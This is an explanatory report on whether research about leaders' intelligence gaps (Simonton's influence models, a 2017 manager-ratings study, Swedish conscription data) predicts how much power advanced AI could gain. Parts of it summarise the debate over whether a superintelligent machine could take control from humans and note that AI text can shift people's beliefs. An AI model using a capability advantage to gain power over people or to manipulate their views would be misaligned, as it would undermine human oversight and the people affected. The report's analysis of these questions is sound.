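# Whether findings about human leadership and intelligence gaps apply to advanced AI systems

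## What is being transferred, and to what

Psychologists have studied for decades how leaders' intelligence relates to their standing with followers. One finding is that co-workers think better of more intelligent managers only up to a point, after which their opinion declines. People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn two opposite conclusions about machines from such findings and from looser observations about how very clever people fare in life.

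On one view, a machine much more intelligent than any person would gain little power over people, because the most intelligent people have gained little. Francois Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that people with extraordinary IQs would already have taken over the world if intelligence determined who holds power. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, make the related point that companies and countries do not pick their leaders by intellect. On the other view, the machine would outmatch people, and the human record is not reassuring because humans differ so little from one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued this in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that all humans occupy "one tiny little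 dot" in the space of possible minds, and that nobody could have inferred from the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket that no human would ever walk on the Moon.

The step in dispute is transfer: the use of a finding about humans to predict what an AI system will do or achieve.

### IQ and the standard deviation

An intelligence quotient (IQ) is a total score on a set of standardised tests. The publisher of a test gives it to a large sample of people and rescales the results so that the average is 100. The rescaled scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell-shaped curve with most people near the middle and few at either end. The usual unit of spread is the standard deviation (SD), which is 15 points on most IQ scales and 16 on some. About two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average, and about 95% within two.

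Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, give an example using an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 16 points. A person with an IQ of 100 outscores half the population, a person at 116 outscores 84.13%, and a person at 132 outscores 97.72%. The first 16-point increase therefore moves a person ahead of another 34% of the population, the second another 14%, and a third, to 148, about 2%.

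An IQ score gives a person's place in a ranking, not an amount like a weight in kilograms, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. The reference point also moves. Average performance rose through the twentieth century, and publishers reset the 100 mark when they revised their tests, so the same set of right answers earned a lower score on the newer scale. A perfect normal curve puts only about eight of the world's eight billion people above an IQ of 190, which is six standard deviations above the average. Giving a machine an IQ of 1,000 therefore means ranking it against a population in which nobody comes close to that score.

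The intelligence gap is the difference in measured intelligence between a person or system and those it tries to influence, expressed in standard deviations (SDs) where a common scale exists. If a manager has an IQ of 124 and their staff average 106, the gap is 18 points, or 1.2 SDs on a scale where one SD is 15 points. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton calculated that a gap of this size is ideal for a leader.

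### Four outcomes

The claim that very intelligent people make poor leaders may be about the ratings they earn, the beliefs they change in others, the results they achieve or the power they hold. Evidence about one of these may have little bearing on the rest.

Much of the research on intelligence and leadership measures what psychologists call perceived leadership, which is how other people rate a leader. Antonakis and colleagues collected ratings of managers from their followers, peers and superiors, and they stress that these ratings are "perceived—and not objective". A manager's ratings can be better or worse than the department's performance would suggest.

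Changing a belief doesn't require a leader, since an anonymous leaflet can do it. Researchers can measure the change by asking people for their views before and after they read an argument, or by comparing readers with people who saw nothing. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that AI-generated content can match human-written content at changing people's beliefs in experimental settings. Such experiments measure whether a text changed its readers' views, but not whether those readers would accept the same system as their manager or do what it told them the following week.

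Results are what a leader or system gets done, such as a year's profit or a working vaccine. The human evidence on results differs from the evidence on ratings. Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* reported the decline in ratings, but it also noted earlier research in which groups with smarter leaders performed better by objective measures. Paul Sackett, a psychologist who took no part in the ratings study, told the magazine that it would be wrong to conclude that organizations shouldn't hire leaders with high IQs. In a summary from the University of Lausanne, John Antonakis, the ratings study's lead author, says he expects a very high IQ to cause less trouble in strategic posts, because others judge people in those posts mainly by whether they meet their targets.

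Antonakis and colleagues describe Simonton's finding that American presidents of greater intellectual brilliance performed better in office overall, but that the most brilliant had been elected by the narrowest margins. They also cite the psychologist Cecil Gibb, who remarked in 1969 that brighter leaders govern more wisely but the public would rather be "ill-governed by people it can understand".

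Power means lasting control over many people or resources, however someone got it. An heir can hold power without having persuaded anyone or accomplished anything, and a dictator can hold it against the wishes of nearly everybody. The people who hold power also don't score highest on tests. Barak and Edelman reproduce figures that Dal Bó and colleagues took from Swedish army entrance examinations, which cover only men. Chief executives of companies with 250 or more employees scored about 0.85 SD above the average, and members of parliament about 0.7. Medical doctors scored higher, at about 1.2, but earned a third as much as the chief executives.

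Writers on opposite sides of the AI debate agree that power and intelligence need separate treatment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect control of advanced AI to stay mainly with people and organisations. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide intelligence into two concepts, capability and power. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect people to lose control. In the book's online supplement, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they grant that greater intelligence may not always turn directly into greater power, but add that a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees could still open between machines and humans. The two sides disagree over how much power a large enough advantage in capability would bring.

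### Four conditions for transfer

Other sciences often face the problem of transfer, which they call external validity. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes a standard definition by the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell, in which external validity concerns how far a causal relationship holds over variation in "persons, settings, treatments, and outcomes". A treatment is whatever differs between the cases being compared, which in leadership research is the leader's intelligence. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a medicine that may lower blood pressure in Germany but not in Mexico, because patients in the two countries differ in their diet and their living and working conditions. Even a randomised experiment cannot guarantee external validity, according to *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*.

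Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, in *External Validity* (2015), develop formal tools for deciding when a finding about one population applies to another. One special case they mention is predicting the effect of one form of a treatment from tests of another form. Forecasts about AI based on studies of human leaders fit this case if machine intelligence and human intelligence are forms of the same thing.

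For findings about intelligence and leadership, the general problem comes down to four conditions.

A finding about people supports a forecast about AI only if both concern the same quantity. Two pupils who each score 90% in spelling have not shown the same skill if one took a harder test. IQ tests rank people against other people, and a machine's score may not measure what a person's score does. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) question whether all intelligences can be ranked on a single scale, as such comparisons assume.

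For the findings to transfer, the gap must lie within the range that researchers have studied. Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 mid-level leaders, a sample in which scores even three SDs above the population average would be rare. No human study, however large, could reach much past six SDs. A forecast about a machine far beyond that point extrapolates beyond any available data.

A finding about human leaders applies to AI systems only if the same mechanism operates in both cases. Antonakis and colleagues give three reasons why followers might turn away from a very intelligent leader: the leader's solutions may be hard to understand, the leader's language may be too complex, and the leader may seem too cerebral to be typical of the group (psychologists call this typicality "group prototypicality"). If followers rate a leader lower because they can't understand what the leader says or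 proposes, the finding carries over only to AI systems that people also struggle to understand. If they rate the leader lower for seeming too cerebral, it carries over only if people judge an AI system by how well it fits their group, as they would judge a colleague.

The study and the claim about AI must concern the same outcome. Someone who cites a decline in leadership ratings as evidence that an intelligent machine could not gain power, or a rise in results as evidence that it could, is drawing a conclusion about a different outcome and needs a further reason to think the two are linked.

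All four conditions assume that the finding is true of humans, since extending an inference that fails for the people in the study cannot make it sound. The conditions can also be met to different degrees, so a prediction may still hold slightly outside the range or for a slightly different outcome.

When a condition fails, the human finding is no longer evidence about the machine, but it does not become evidence for the opposite conclusion. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky says he is assessing only the validity of Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that a machine able to improve its own design would rapidly become far more intelligent than humans. His comparison between humans and chimpanzees is also a transfer, from a gap between two species to a gap between a species and a machine. It needs the same checks: whether humans exceed chimpanzees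 in the same quantity in which a machine might exceed humans, and whether that advantage would work by the same means.

### Which machines

In this debate, "advanced AI" can mean two kinds of system, one of which already exists. The existing kind is general-purpose AI, which Bengio and colleagues define as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. They estimate that at least 700 million people use the leading ones every week. Most of the evidence on persuasion comes from language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

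These systems have an uneven profile, which Bengio and colleagues call "jagged". Their February 2026 review reports gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, but also trouble with counting the objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Systems have improved quickly since then and particular weaknesses may not last, but the pattern makes it hard to state a single intelligence gap between a system and its users, because the system may be far ahead of them in one subject and behind them in another.

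The other kind of system is hypothetical, and both opening conclusions are mainly about it. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a mind with a brain 100 times the size of John von Neumann's, the twentieth-century mathematician often named as the cleverest person of his age. It would think a million times faster and surpass every human talent, not only mathematical ones. Barak and Edelman are willing to assume that future systems will have better cognitive skills than humans, but they doubt that this would help much in setting long-term strategy.

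Researchers can test whether people follow an existing language model's explanations, change their minds after talking to it or accept its instructions, but they cannot run any experiments on hypothetical systems far more intelligent than any human. Applying a result from a 2026 chatbot to such a system is therefore a separate transfer, subject to the same conditions on quantity, range, mechanism and outcome.

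## How Simonton derived an ideal gap between leader and followers

Simonton published the calculation behind his ideal gap of about 1.2 SDs in *Intelligence and Personal Influence in Groups* (*Psychological Review*, 1985). No one checked the calculation against data on leaders until the 2017 ratings study, which Simonton calls a "much belated empirical test" in *Representative Journal Articles*.

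The theory consists of four models, each adding one consideration to the model before it. Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, describes the outcome as a person's influence over the other members of a group, but the 2017 study tested the theory on perceived leadership.

Let z be how many standard deviations the leader scores above the group's average, and let Φ(z) be the share of a normally distributed group that scores below z. If the standard deviation is 16 IQ points, a leader with an IQ of 116 in a group that averages 100 has z = 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

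### Model 1: outscoring the group

influence = Φ(z)

In the first model, only the ability to solve problems matters. People accept a leader who seems better at it than they are, so a leader's influence grows with the share of the group that the leader outscores. Influence never falls as intelligence rises, but it grows more slowly as fewer people are left to outscore. A leader with an IQ of 120 already outscores 89% of an average group, and Simonton concludes that intelligence has a negligible connection with influence beyond that point.

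The ceiling arises because Simonton counts how many people the leader outscores instead of measuring how far ahead the leader is. A leader three SDs above the average outscores 99.87% of the group, and a leader six SDs above outscores practically everyone, so the formula gives them almost the same influence even though one is twice as far above the average. If influence depended on how much better the leader's solutions were, there would be no particular reason for the curve to flatten at 120.

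### Model 2: being understood

influence = Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)

Model 1 assumes that everyone can understand the leader. In Model 2, Simonton drops that assumption and sets a comprehension limit, c, of one SD, so the leader influences only people whose IQs are up to 16 points below the leader's. In an average group, a leader with an IQ of 116 influences everyone between 100 and 116, or 34% of the group, but a leader at 132 influences only those between 116 and 132, or less than 14%.

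The leader's potential followers thus fall within a band of fixed width that moves up the bell curve as the leader's intelligence rises. The band contains the most people when it runs from half an SD below the average to half an SD above. The leader is at the top of the band, so the number of potential followers peaks when the leader is at z = 0.5, or an IQ of 108. The band from 92 to 108 holds 38.3% of the group, a share that Antonakis and colleagues call the "comprehension proportion".

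This formula doesn't count people more intelligent than the leader as followers, although they would presumably understand what the leader says. Simonton treats them as rivals, and in Model 2 they have no effect.

### Model 3: being open to challenge

influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

In an average group, 31% of people are more intelligent than a leader with an IQ of 108, and any of them might show the leader to be wrong. In Model 3, Simonton subtracts the proportion of these potential critics, 1 − Φ(z), from the proportion of people who can follow the leader.

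To find the new peak, suppose that the leader's intelligence rises by a very small amount. At the top of the band the leader overtakes a few people, and each of them counts twice, because each stops being a possible critic and becomes a possible follower. At the bottom of the band a few people lose the thread, and each of them counts once. The number of people at any position is proportional to the height of the bell curve there, written φ(z). Influence stops rising when the gain at the top equals the loss at the bottom:

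2φ(z) = φ(z − 1)

The height of the curve is proportional to e^(−z²/2). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln 2 − z²/2 = −(z − 1)²/2

which simplifies to

z = 0.5 + ln 2 ≈ 1.19

Simonton used an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 16 points, on which the ideal leader of an average group has an IQ of 119. This is equivalent to 118 on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, which is the figure in the University of Lausanne's *The leadership IQ dilemma*. About 12% of the group would be more intelligent than this leader.

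The table works out the formulas for a leader at the group's average, one near the ideal and one far above it.

| Leader's position | Model 1: share outscored | Model 2: share able to follow | Criticism proportion | Model 3: followers minus critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0 (IQ 100) | 0.500 | 0.341 | 0.500 | −0.159 |
| z = 1.2 (IQ 119) | 0.885 | 0.306 | 0.115 | 0.191 |
| z = 3 (IQ 148) | 0.999 | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

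The average leader has more potential critics than followers, so the score is negative. The leader with an IQ of 148 has almost no critics but also almost no followers, and has about a tenth of the ideal leader's influence. As the gap grows further, the score approaches zero without going below it, so in Model 3 the group ignores a hugely intelligent leader rather than turning against them. An opinion piece in City Journal (2024) quotes Simonton as saying that a person with an IQ above 156 would do no better than one with an IQ of 103. The formula gives an equivalent IQ of about 105.

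The downturn past the peak comes entirely from the comprehension limit. Criticism cannot cause it, because the share of people able to challenge a leader shrinks as the leader's intelligence rises. Subtracting that share lowers the result most for leaders of modest intelligence, which moves the peak up from 108 to 119.

### Model 4: measuring from the group

Most leaders do not lead a cross-section of the population. Antonakis and colleagues contrast juvenile gangs with national parliaments, and Simonton's Model 4 allows for such differences by measuring z from the group's own average. The ideal leader of a group with an average IQ of 110 has an IQ of about 129. By the same rule, a person with an IQ of 148, whom an average group would barely follow, is well placed to lead a group averaging 129. The University of Lausanne gives the example of Sheldon Cooper, the physicist in the television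 comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, who could be an effective leader if he found people almost as clever as himself.

A case from 1926 fits the idea. The psychologist Leta Hollingworth described a nine-year-old boy with an IQ above 145 who used words like "reciprocal" and "capitulate" and was an outcast among his classmates. As City Journal retells it, he became the class leader after moving to a class of gifted children, who understood what he was saying. His own intelligence hadn't changed, but the gap between him and his classmates was smaller. One child is weak evidence, though, and he may have got on better for other reasons, such as shared interests.

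Simonton also draws a testable prediction from Model 4. Across groups, average IQ should correlate highly with the IQ of the most influential member, with a gap of 8 to 20 points between the two, depending on the version of the model. The lower figure equals the half SD in Model 2, and the upper figure is close to the 19 points in Model 3.

The ideal gap of 19 points applies to a group whose IQ scores vary as much as the general population's. A company that hires people with similar qualifications for similar jobs will usually have a narrower spread. If its staff's scores varied three-quarters as much, the ideal gap would shrink to about 14 points (this report's calculation from the Model 3 formula, not Simonton's). A manager could then exceed the ideal gap at a lower IQ than the 19-point figure implies.

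### Groups that want support and groups that want answers

The ideal gap also depends on whether the group's goals are mainly social-emotional, such as keeping members motivated and on good terms, or mainly about finishing a task. According to Antonakis and colleagues, the ideal gap is 1.2 SDs when both kinds of goal matter about equally. It is smaller when social-emotional goals dominate and larger when the task does.

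They add that Model 2, which leaves critics out, is particularly useful where social-emotional needs matter most. This suggests a way to express the difference, again in original arithmetic. Multiply the criticism proportion by a weight w before subtracting it, and the peak moves to

z = 0.5 + ln(1 + w)

The ideal gap is half an SD with a weight of zero, or 8 IQ points on a scale with an SD of 16. It is the familiar 19 points with a weight of one, and nearly 26 with a weight of two. A low weight would suit a group that needs encouragement, which loses a lot when it can't follow its leader but little when a member could win an argument against the leader. A high weight would suit a group designing a bridge, which has more to fear from a leader whose errors a smarter colleague would have caught.

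Giving criticism more weight moves the peak, but the curve still falls beyond it. The University of Lausanne makes a stronger claim about strategic posts such as chief executive, suggesting that intelligence above the optimum brings less additional benefit but does no harm. That is the shape of Model 1, and no value of w produces it while the comprehension limit stays in place. The claim needs a separate reason why comprehension stops mattering at the top of a company, for instance that a board can read the accounts without following the reasoning that led to them.

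### What happens when the comprehension limit moves

Since the downturn depends on the comprehension limit, the natural next step is to let c take values other than one SD. The derivation and figures that follow are original arithmetic on Simonton's formula, not results from Simonton or from Antonakis and colleagues. With a general limit, Model 3 becomes

influence = 2Φ(z) − Φ(z − c) − 1

and the balance between people gained and people lost becomes 2φ(z) = φ(z − c). Taking logarithms as before gives ln 2 = cz − c²/2, so that

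ideal gap = c/2 + (ln 2)/c

Setting c = 1 returns Simonton's 1.19. Other limits give the following results.

| Comprehension limit c | Ideal gap | Influence at the ideal gap | Influence at a gap of 3 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 1.64 SDs | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 1 SD | 1.19 SDs | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 2 SDs | 1.35 SDs | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 3 SDs | 1.73 SDs | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 4 SDs | 2.17 SDs | 0.94 | 0.84 |
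| No limit | None | None | 0.997 |

The peak disappears in the last row. As c grows without limit, the share of people too far below the leader to understand them, Φ(z − c), falls to zero, and the formula reduces to 2Φ(z) − 1. This is Model 1 on a different scale, and it keeps rising with z. So if everyone can understand the leader, there is no ideal level of intelligence, even though the formula still includes all potential critics.

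The table also shows that c is hard to estimate from the position of the peak. The ideal gap is smallest, at 1.18 SDs, when c is also 1.18, and it changes slowly on either side of that value. Doubling c from one SD to two moves the ideal by only about 0.15 SD, or two to three IQ points. A study that found the best-rated leaders about 1.2 SDs above their groups would fit Simonton's formula, but it would fit almost as well if c were 50% larger. The possible values of c differ more clearly in how steeply influence falls at large gaps. At three SDs, a leader keeps about a tenth of the peak influence if c is one SD and more than a quarter if c is two. Measuring that fall requires many leaders far above the ideal gap, and they are rare.

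### Leaders who simplify

A limit on comprehension matters only if leaders speak at their own level. In Model 2, Antonakis and colleagues explicitly assume that leaders honestly signal how intelligent they are and do not "dumb down" what they say. They suggest that a leader might avoid doing so because less intelligent listeners may find a simplified message condescending, and the leader's peers and superiors may find it unsophisticated.

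They add that the assumption would fail if very intelligent leaders made their message understandable to everyone and listeners both above and below them in intelligence accepted it. Comprehension would then be irrelevant, and Model 1 would apply more widely. Influence would level off as intelligence rose but not decline.

A leader would not even need to reach everyone. Suppose that a leader three SDs above the group learned to talk exactly like someone 1.2 SDs above it, and that critics judged only what they heard. By the Model 3 formula this leader's influence would rise from 0.02 to 0.19, which is as much as the ideal leader has. Every leader above the ideal could do the same, so the downturn would become a plateau. A leader who spoke at the level of someone half an SD above the average, while critics still knew the leader's real ability, would do better still, at 0.38. (These figures,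 too, are original arithmetic.)

The sources differ on how far people can do this. According to the University of Lausanne, becoming or even appearing less smart is unlikely to be practical for a very intelligent leader. City Journal observes that bright children often do adapt, for example by avoiding vocabulary that sets them apart or by learning to talk about sports. Such adaptation seems more common than the inability to adapt. Teachers, doctors and barristers simplify as part of their work, and listeners resent it mainly when they notice it and feel talked down to. Experiments would be needed to show whether a machine can simplify without causing that resentment.

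A complicated plan can still be hard to carry out after a leader explains it in simple words, and Scientific American lists solutions that are harder to implement among Simonton's reasons for the downturn. Plain speech also might not help a leader whom the group finds too cerebral. Antonakis and colleagues connect that objection to Model 2 by saying that a leader who is hard to understand seems less typical of the group. But the formula has no term for typicality, so modeling a decline in which followers turned away from a leader they understood perfectly well would require a different equation.

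### Assumptions with support and assumptions without

Antonakis and colleagues list four assumptions behind the theory. The first is that intelligence is normally distributed in the population and in groups taken from it. The second is that more intelligent people solve problems better and communicate in more sophisticated ways. The third is that groups differ in how much they emphasise social-emotional or task goals, and the fourth is that they differ in average intelligence.

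Most of these assumptions have some independent support. The way publishers scale IQ scores makes the first close to true of the population, though it is less certain for a team of ten hired by one manager. Antonakis and colleagues cite earlier research across many occupations for the link between intelligence and both problem-solving and communication. Test publishers report different averages for different groups, such as 104 to 108 for clerical and general office workers. The difference in goals is plausible, but Antonakis and colleagues quantify it only for the case where both kinds of goal matter equally.

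The assumptions that set the size of the ideal gap have less evidence behind them. Antonakis and colleagues put the comprehension limit at about one standard deviation, but they cite no experiment that tested whether listeners of known intelligence could follow speakers of known intelligence. They also offer no measurement showing that one potential critic cancels exactly one potential follower. Both assumptions look like stipulations that are reasonable for a first model but open to change.

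The formula also simplifies by giving the comprehension band a sharp edge. It counts a listener 15 points below the leader as understanding, but not one 17 points below. Real understanding presumably fades as the gap grows. If it faded to nothing, influence would still fall towards zero at very large gaps, though more gradually. But if a fifth of listeners could follow a speaker at any distance, influence at very large gaps would level off at 0.2, slightly above the peak in Simonton's version.

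In Simonton's formula, a leader also has no influence over people who cannot follow the leader's reasoning. Yet a patient who cannot judge a surgeon's argument for an operation may still agree to it because the surgeon has a good record. None of the four models includes this kind of trust, which could let a leader influence people even when the intelligence gap is too wide for them to understand the leader's reasoning.

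## What studies of human leaders have found

### The ratings study

Antonakis and colleagues tested Simonton's theory on 379 mid-level managers, collecting ratings of them over six years. About a quarter were women. The managers came from seven multinational companies and two executive courses, and they worked in 30 countries, most often Switzerland. They had no say in who rated them. Their companies' human resources offices supplied about a dozen names for each manager, mainly subordinates but also some peers and the manager's boss. In total, 2,905 people filled in an anonymous questionnaire.

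The managers took the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a 12-minute intelligence test, in English and under supervision. Doubling a Wonderlic score and adding 60 gives an approximate IQ, so 30 points correspond to an IQ of 120. The researchers had scores for only 171 of the managers, because giving the test was impractical at half of their data-gathering sessions. These 171 averaged 25.3 points, or an IQ of about 111. Managers with and without a score were similar in age, sex and personality.

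The questionnaire covered 13 leadership styles. People associate ten of them with effective leaders and the other three, such as avoiding decisions, with poor leaders. Five of the ten are "transformational", such as inspiring people and treating them as individuals. Four are "instrumental", such as forming a strategy and helping people do their work. The tenth is rewarding people for what they achieve.

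For each style, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

rating = a + b₁x + b₂x² + controls

Here x is the manager's Wonderlic score, measured in standard deviations from the sample's average. The controls are age, sex, five personality traits, company, country and year. The slope of the curve is b₁ + 2b₂x. If b₂ is negative, the curve peaks where the slope is zero, at x = −b₁/(2b₂). The researchers expected the peak at an IQ of 124, which is 18 points above the average they assumed for the managers' staff (106).

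The curve bent downwards for all ten effective styles. The bend was statistically significant for eight of them, seven at the 5% level and one (inspirational motivation) only at the 10% level. When the researchers used a method that included all 379 managers, the bend was significant for six. In the main analysis, the peaks for the eight styles fell between IQs of 117 and 122, with an average of 120. The difference from the predicted 124 was within sampling error. Antonakis and colleagues suggest that the peak may have been lower than predicted because they overestimated the staff's average IQ, or because these managers' jobs involved somewhat more looking after people than the even balance the theory assumes.

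The researchers had also predicted that the most and least intelligent managers would score highest on the three poor styles, but the data didn't support this. The British Psychological Society wrote in a summary of the study that very smart leaders "weren't falling prey to bad approaches". Their co-workers saw them use good approaches less.

### How firm the downturn is

A curve can bend downwards but fall only slightly, or not at all, within the range of the data. The evidence that ratings actually fall comes from the slopes at the top of that range. The table gives the average slopes that Antonakis and colleagues report for the eight styles. A slope of −0.61 means that, at that point, ratings fall at a rate of 0.61 SD per additional SD of intelligence.

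| Wonderlic score | IQ equivalent | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 106 | +0.55 |
| 25.3 (sample average) | 111 | +0.33 |
| 32.5 | 124 | −0.37 |
| 35 | 128 | −0.61 |

One sentence in the accepted manuscript gives the slope at 35 points as −0.37, but the manuscript's table lists that figure at 32.5 points. The average slope at 35 points is significant at the 5% level. Of the eight styles, three individually show a significant fall at 35 points at the 5% level, and two more do at the 10% level.

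The reported slopes probably overstate how steeply ratings fall. A parabola's slope changes by the same amount with every point of score and reaches zero at the peak. The researchers put the peak at 30 points, but their slopes reach zero at about 28.7. If the slope were +0.33 at the sample average and the peak were at 30, the slope at 35 points would be only about −0.34. The figures for each individual style show the same mismatch. This may be because the researchers standardised the squared term separately when they calculated the slopes but not when they located the peaks. The mismatch affects how steep the curve is at high scores, but not whether it bends.

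The study included few very intelligent managers, so it offers limited evidence about how co-workers see them. The 171 scores ranged from 11 to 43, equivalent to IQs of 82 to 146. If the scores were normally distributed, about 38 managers scored above the curve's peak and only about ten scored above 35. (This report calculated these counts from the sample's average and SD.) Removing the highest score, a possible outlier, made the curve's bend slightly stronger, so one unusual manager did not produce it.

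A parabola with a negative b₂ must fall after its peak as fast as it rose before it, so it cannot represent ratings that rise and then level off, as Simonton's Model 1 predicts. If ratings levelled off at an IQ of 120, a fitted parabola could still show a fall, because the many managers below the peak would largely determine its shape. Fitting a separate straight line to the 38 managers above the peak would test the fall more directly, but the estimate would be imprecise with so few managers.

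Even if the fall is real, it is modest for most of the managers it affects. The curve is symmetrical around an IQ of 120, so a manager with an IQ of 130 gets the same predicted ratings as one with an IQ of 110, which is about average for this sample. A manager with an IQ of 140 gets the same predicted ratings as one with an IQ of 100. Adding the squared term explained, on average, a further 3.4% of the variation in ratings across the 13 styles, compared with only about 0.5% for the straight-line effect of intelligence.

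Antonakis and colleagues checked whether they had merely fitted noise. They predicted each manager's ratings from an equation fitted to all the others, and the average error was 0.333 with intelligence in the equation and 0.370 without it. The bend also remained when they removed the controls for company, country and year. It would be surprising if chance alone had produced all these results, but the researchers ask for larger and more varied samples before anyone draws definite conclusions about the curve or its peak.

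### What the study did not measure

Simonton's theory is about the gap between a leader and a group, but the researchers never tested the followers. They assumed an average IQ of 106, based on the test publisher's figures for clerical and office workers, which puts the observed peak 14 points, or 0.93 SD, above the staff. The ideal gap would be 8 points, as Simonton's Model 2 predicts, if the staff of these multinationals averaged 112, and 20 points if they averaged 100. The study therefore supports a peak near an IQ of 120 for managers of this kind much better than it supports any particular ideal gap.

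The study also did not establish the cause of the decline. The questionnaire did not measure whether followers understood their managers or whether the managers seemed typical of the group. Companies might promote a brilliant engineer despite weak social skills but require good social skills from a less brilliant candidate for the same post. The most intelligent managers would then earn lower ratings even if everyone understood them. Controlling for personality removes some of this effect but probably not all. Language may also have affected the results, since most of the managers worked outside English-speaking countries and took a timed test in English.

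The researchers found similar peaks for satisfaction with the leader and for the leader's effectiveness, but both measures came from the same questionnaire and so were also based on opinions.

### Performance in other studies

Earlier research mostly looked for a straight-line relationship. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. According to Antonakis and colleagues, it found a correlation of 0.17 between leaders' test scores and other people's judgements of them. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and one of 0.17 means intelligence accounts for about 3% of the variation in those judgements. A relationship that rises and then falls would produce a weak straight-line correlation, but so would one that is steady but weak.

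Intelligence correlates more strongly with job performance in general, though researchers have lowered their estimates. Sackett (2023) reports a correlation of 0.31, while Schmidt and Hunter reported 0.51 in 1998. Much of the dispute concerns range restriction, the distortion that occurs when a study includes only a narrow part of a variable's range. Employers tend to reject low-scoring applicants, so employees' scores vary less than applicants' do and the correlation looks weaker than it is. Researchers adjust for this, and Sackett argues that earlier adjustments were too large. The managers' scores in the 2017 study also varied somewhat less than the general population's, with an SD of 6.2 Wonderlic points compared with 7.3, and Antonakis and colleagues did not adjust for this.

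American presidents provide the best-known evidence about leaders at the very top. Using Simonton's 2002 data on 41 presidents, Antonakis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between estimated intelligence and historians' ratings of performance in office. The correlation barely changed when they controlled for wars, scandals, assassination and whether the president had been a war hero. There were too few presidents to test whether the relationship was curved. The small sample also makes the correlation uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.73 (original arithmetic).

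In *Presidential IQ, openness, intellectual brilliance, and leadership*, Simonton (2006) estimated IQ scores for 42 presidents by combining several published assessments; none of the presidents took an IQ test for this research. Only eight had an earlier IQ estimate, so he estimated the rest statistically from assessments of their intellectual brilliance and openness to experience. According to Good Authority's *Even if Trump is as smart as he says he is*, the brilliance scores came from independent judges who rated presidents on 300 descriptors taken from biographies, including "intelligent" and "wise".

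The resulting IQs ranged from 118 to 165, according to Scientific American's *How Smart Should the President Be?*, and rated greatness rose linearly with them. A president at the top of that range would have been about 65 points above the average voter, far beyond the gap at which Simonton's theory predicts the most influence. But biographers may describe a president as wise partly because they think he governed well, which would raise the correlation even if intelligence had no effect on performance. These data are therefore some evidence that high intelligence doesn't harm performance in high office, but they can't show how much it helps.

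### Whether high ability harms life outcomes

The idea that more intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 120 has spread well beyond leadership research. Antonakis and colleagues trace one popular version to Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers*. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested the idea in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, using data on 48,558 people from four long-running American and British studies. Each study measured ability in youth and followed a representative group into later life.

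People with higher ability tended to do better on most measures of work, education, health and social life. The researchers found no point beyond which more ability stopped helping, and no evidence of any downside. On average, a curve explained only about 0.1% more of the variation in outcomes than a straight line did, compared with 3.4% more in the ratings study. Most of the curves they found were too slight to matter in practice or did not appear again in another group.

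This sample provides much better evidence about high scorers than a sample of 171 managers can. If its scores followed a normal curve, about 1,100 people in it would have scored more than two SDs above the average. However, the study measured life outcomes such as income and health, not leadership ratings. Someone can earn a good income and enjoy good health while colleagues find them hard to follow, so a steady rise in life outcomes doesn't contradict a fall in leadership ratings. The rise does count against any general claim that very high intelligence is a handicap.

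Later research has found complications. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* (2023) found that people with average ability had the most debt and those at both ends of the scale had the least. For most people, though, the relationship between ability and the measures of wealth was nearly linear. *An exploration into the causal relationships between educational attainment, intelligence, and wellbeing* (2024) used genetic data and found that intelligence had a negative effect on wellbeing. It found no evidence of a curve, so the effect would apply at every level of intelligence, not only at high levels.

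### Who reaches positions of power in Sweden

Swedish military records come closer than any of these studies to measuring who obtains power. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked conscription test results to later occupations for men born between 1951 and 1980. About 90% of men in these age groups enlisted, and nearly all took the tests at 18 or 19, before university could affect their scores.

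The army reported cognitive ability from 1 to 9. A score of 5 covers the middle 20% of men, and scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9 cover the next 17%, 12%, 7% and 4%. Each step in the middle of the scale is half an SD wide. A psychologist also interviewed men who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score for qualities such as social maturity, perseverance and emotional stability. The table shows averages for 2011. The third column converts the cognitive scores using the population average of 5.1 and SD of 1.9.

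| Occupation | Cognitive score | SDs above average | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.21 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.00 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.89 | 6.5 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.84 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.68 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.58 | 6.4 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 0.42 | 5.8 |
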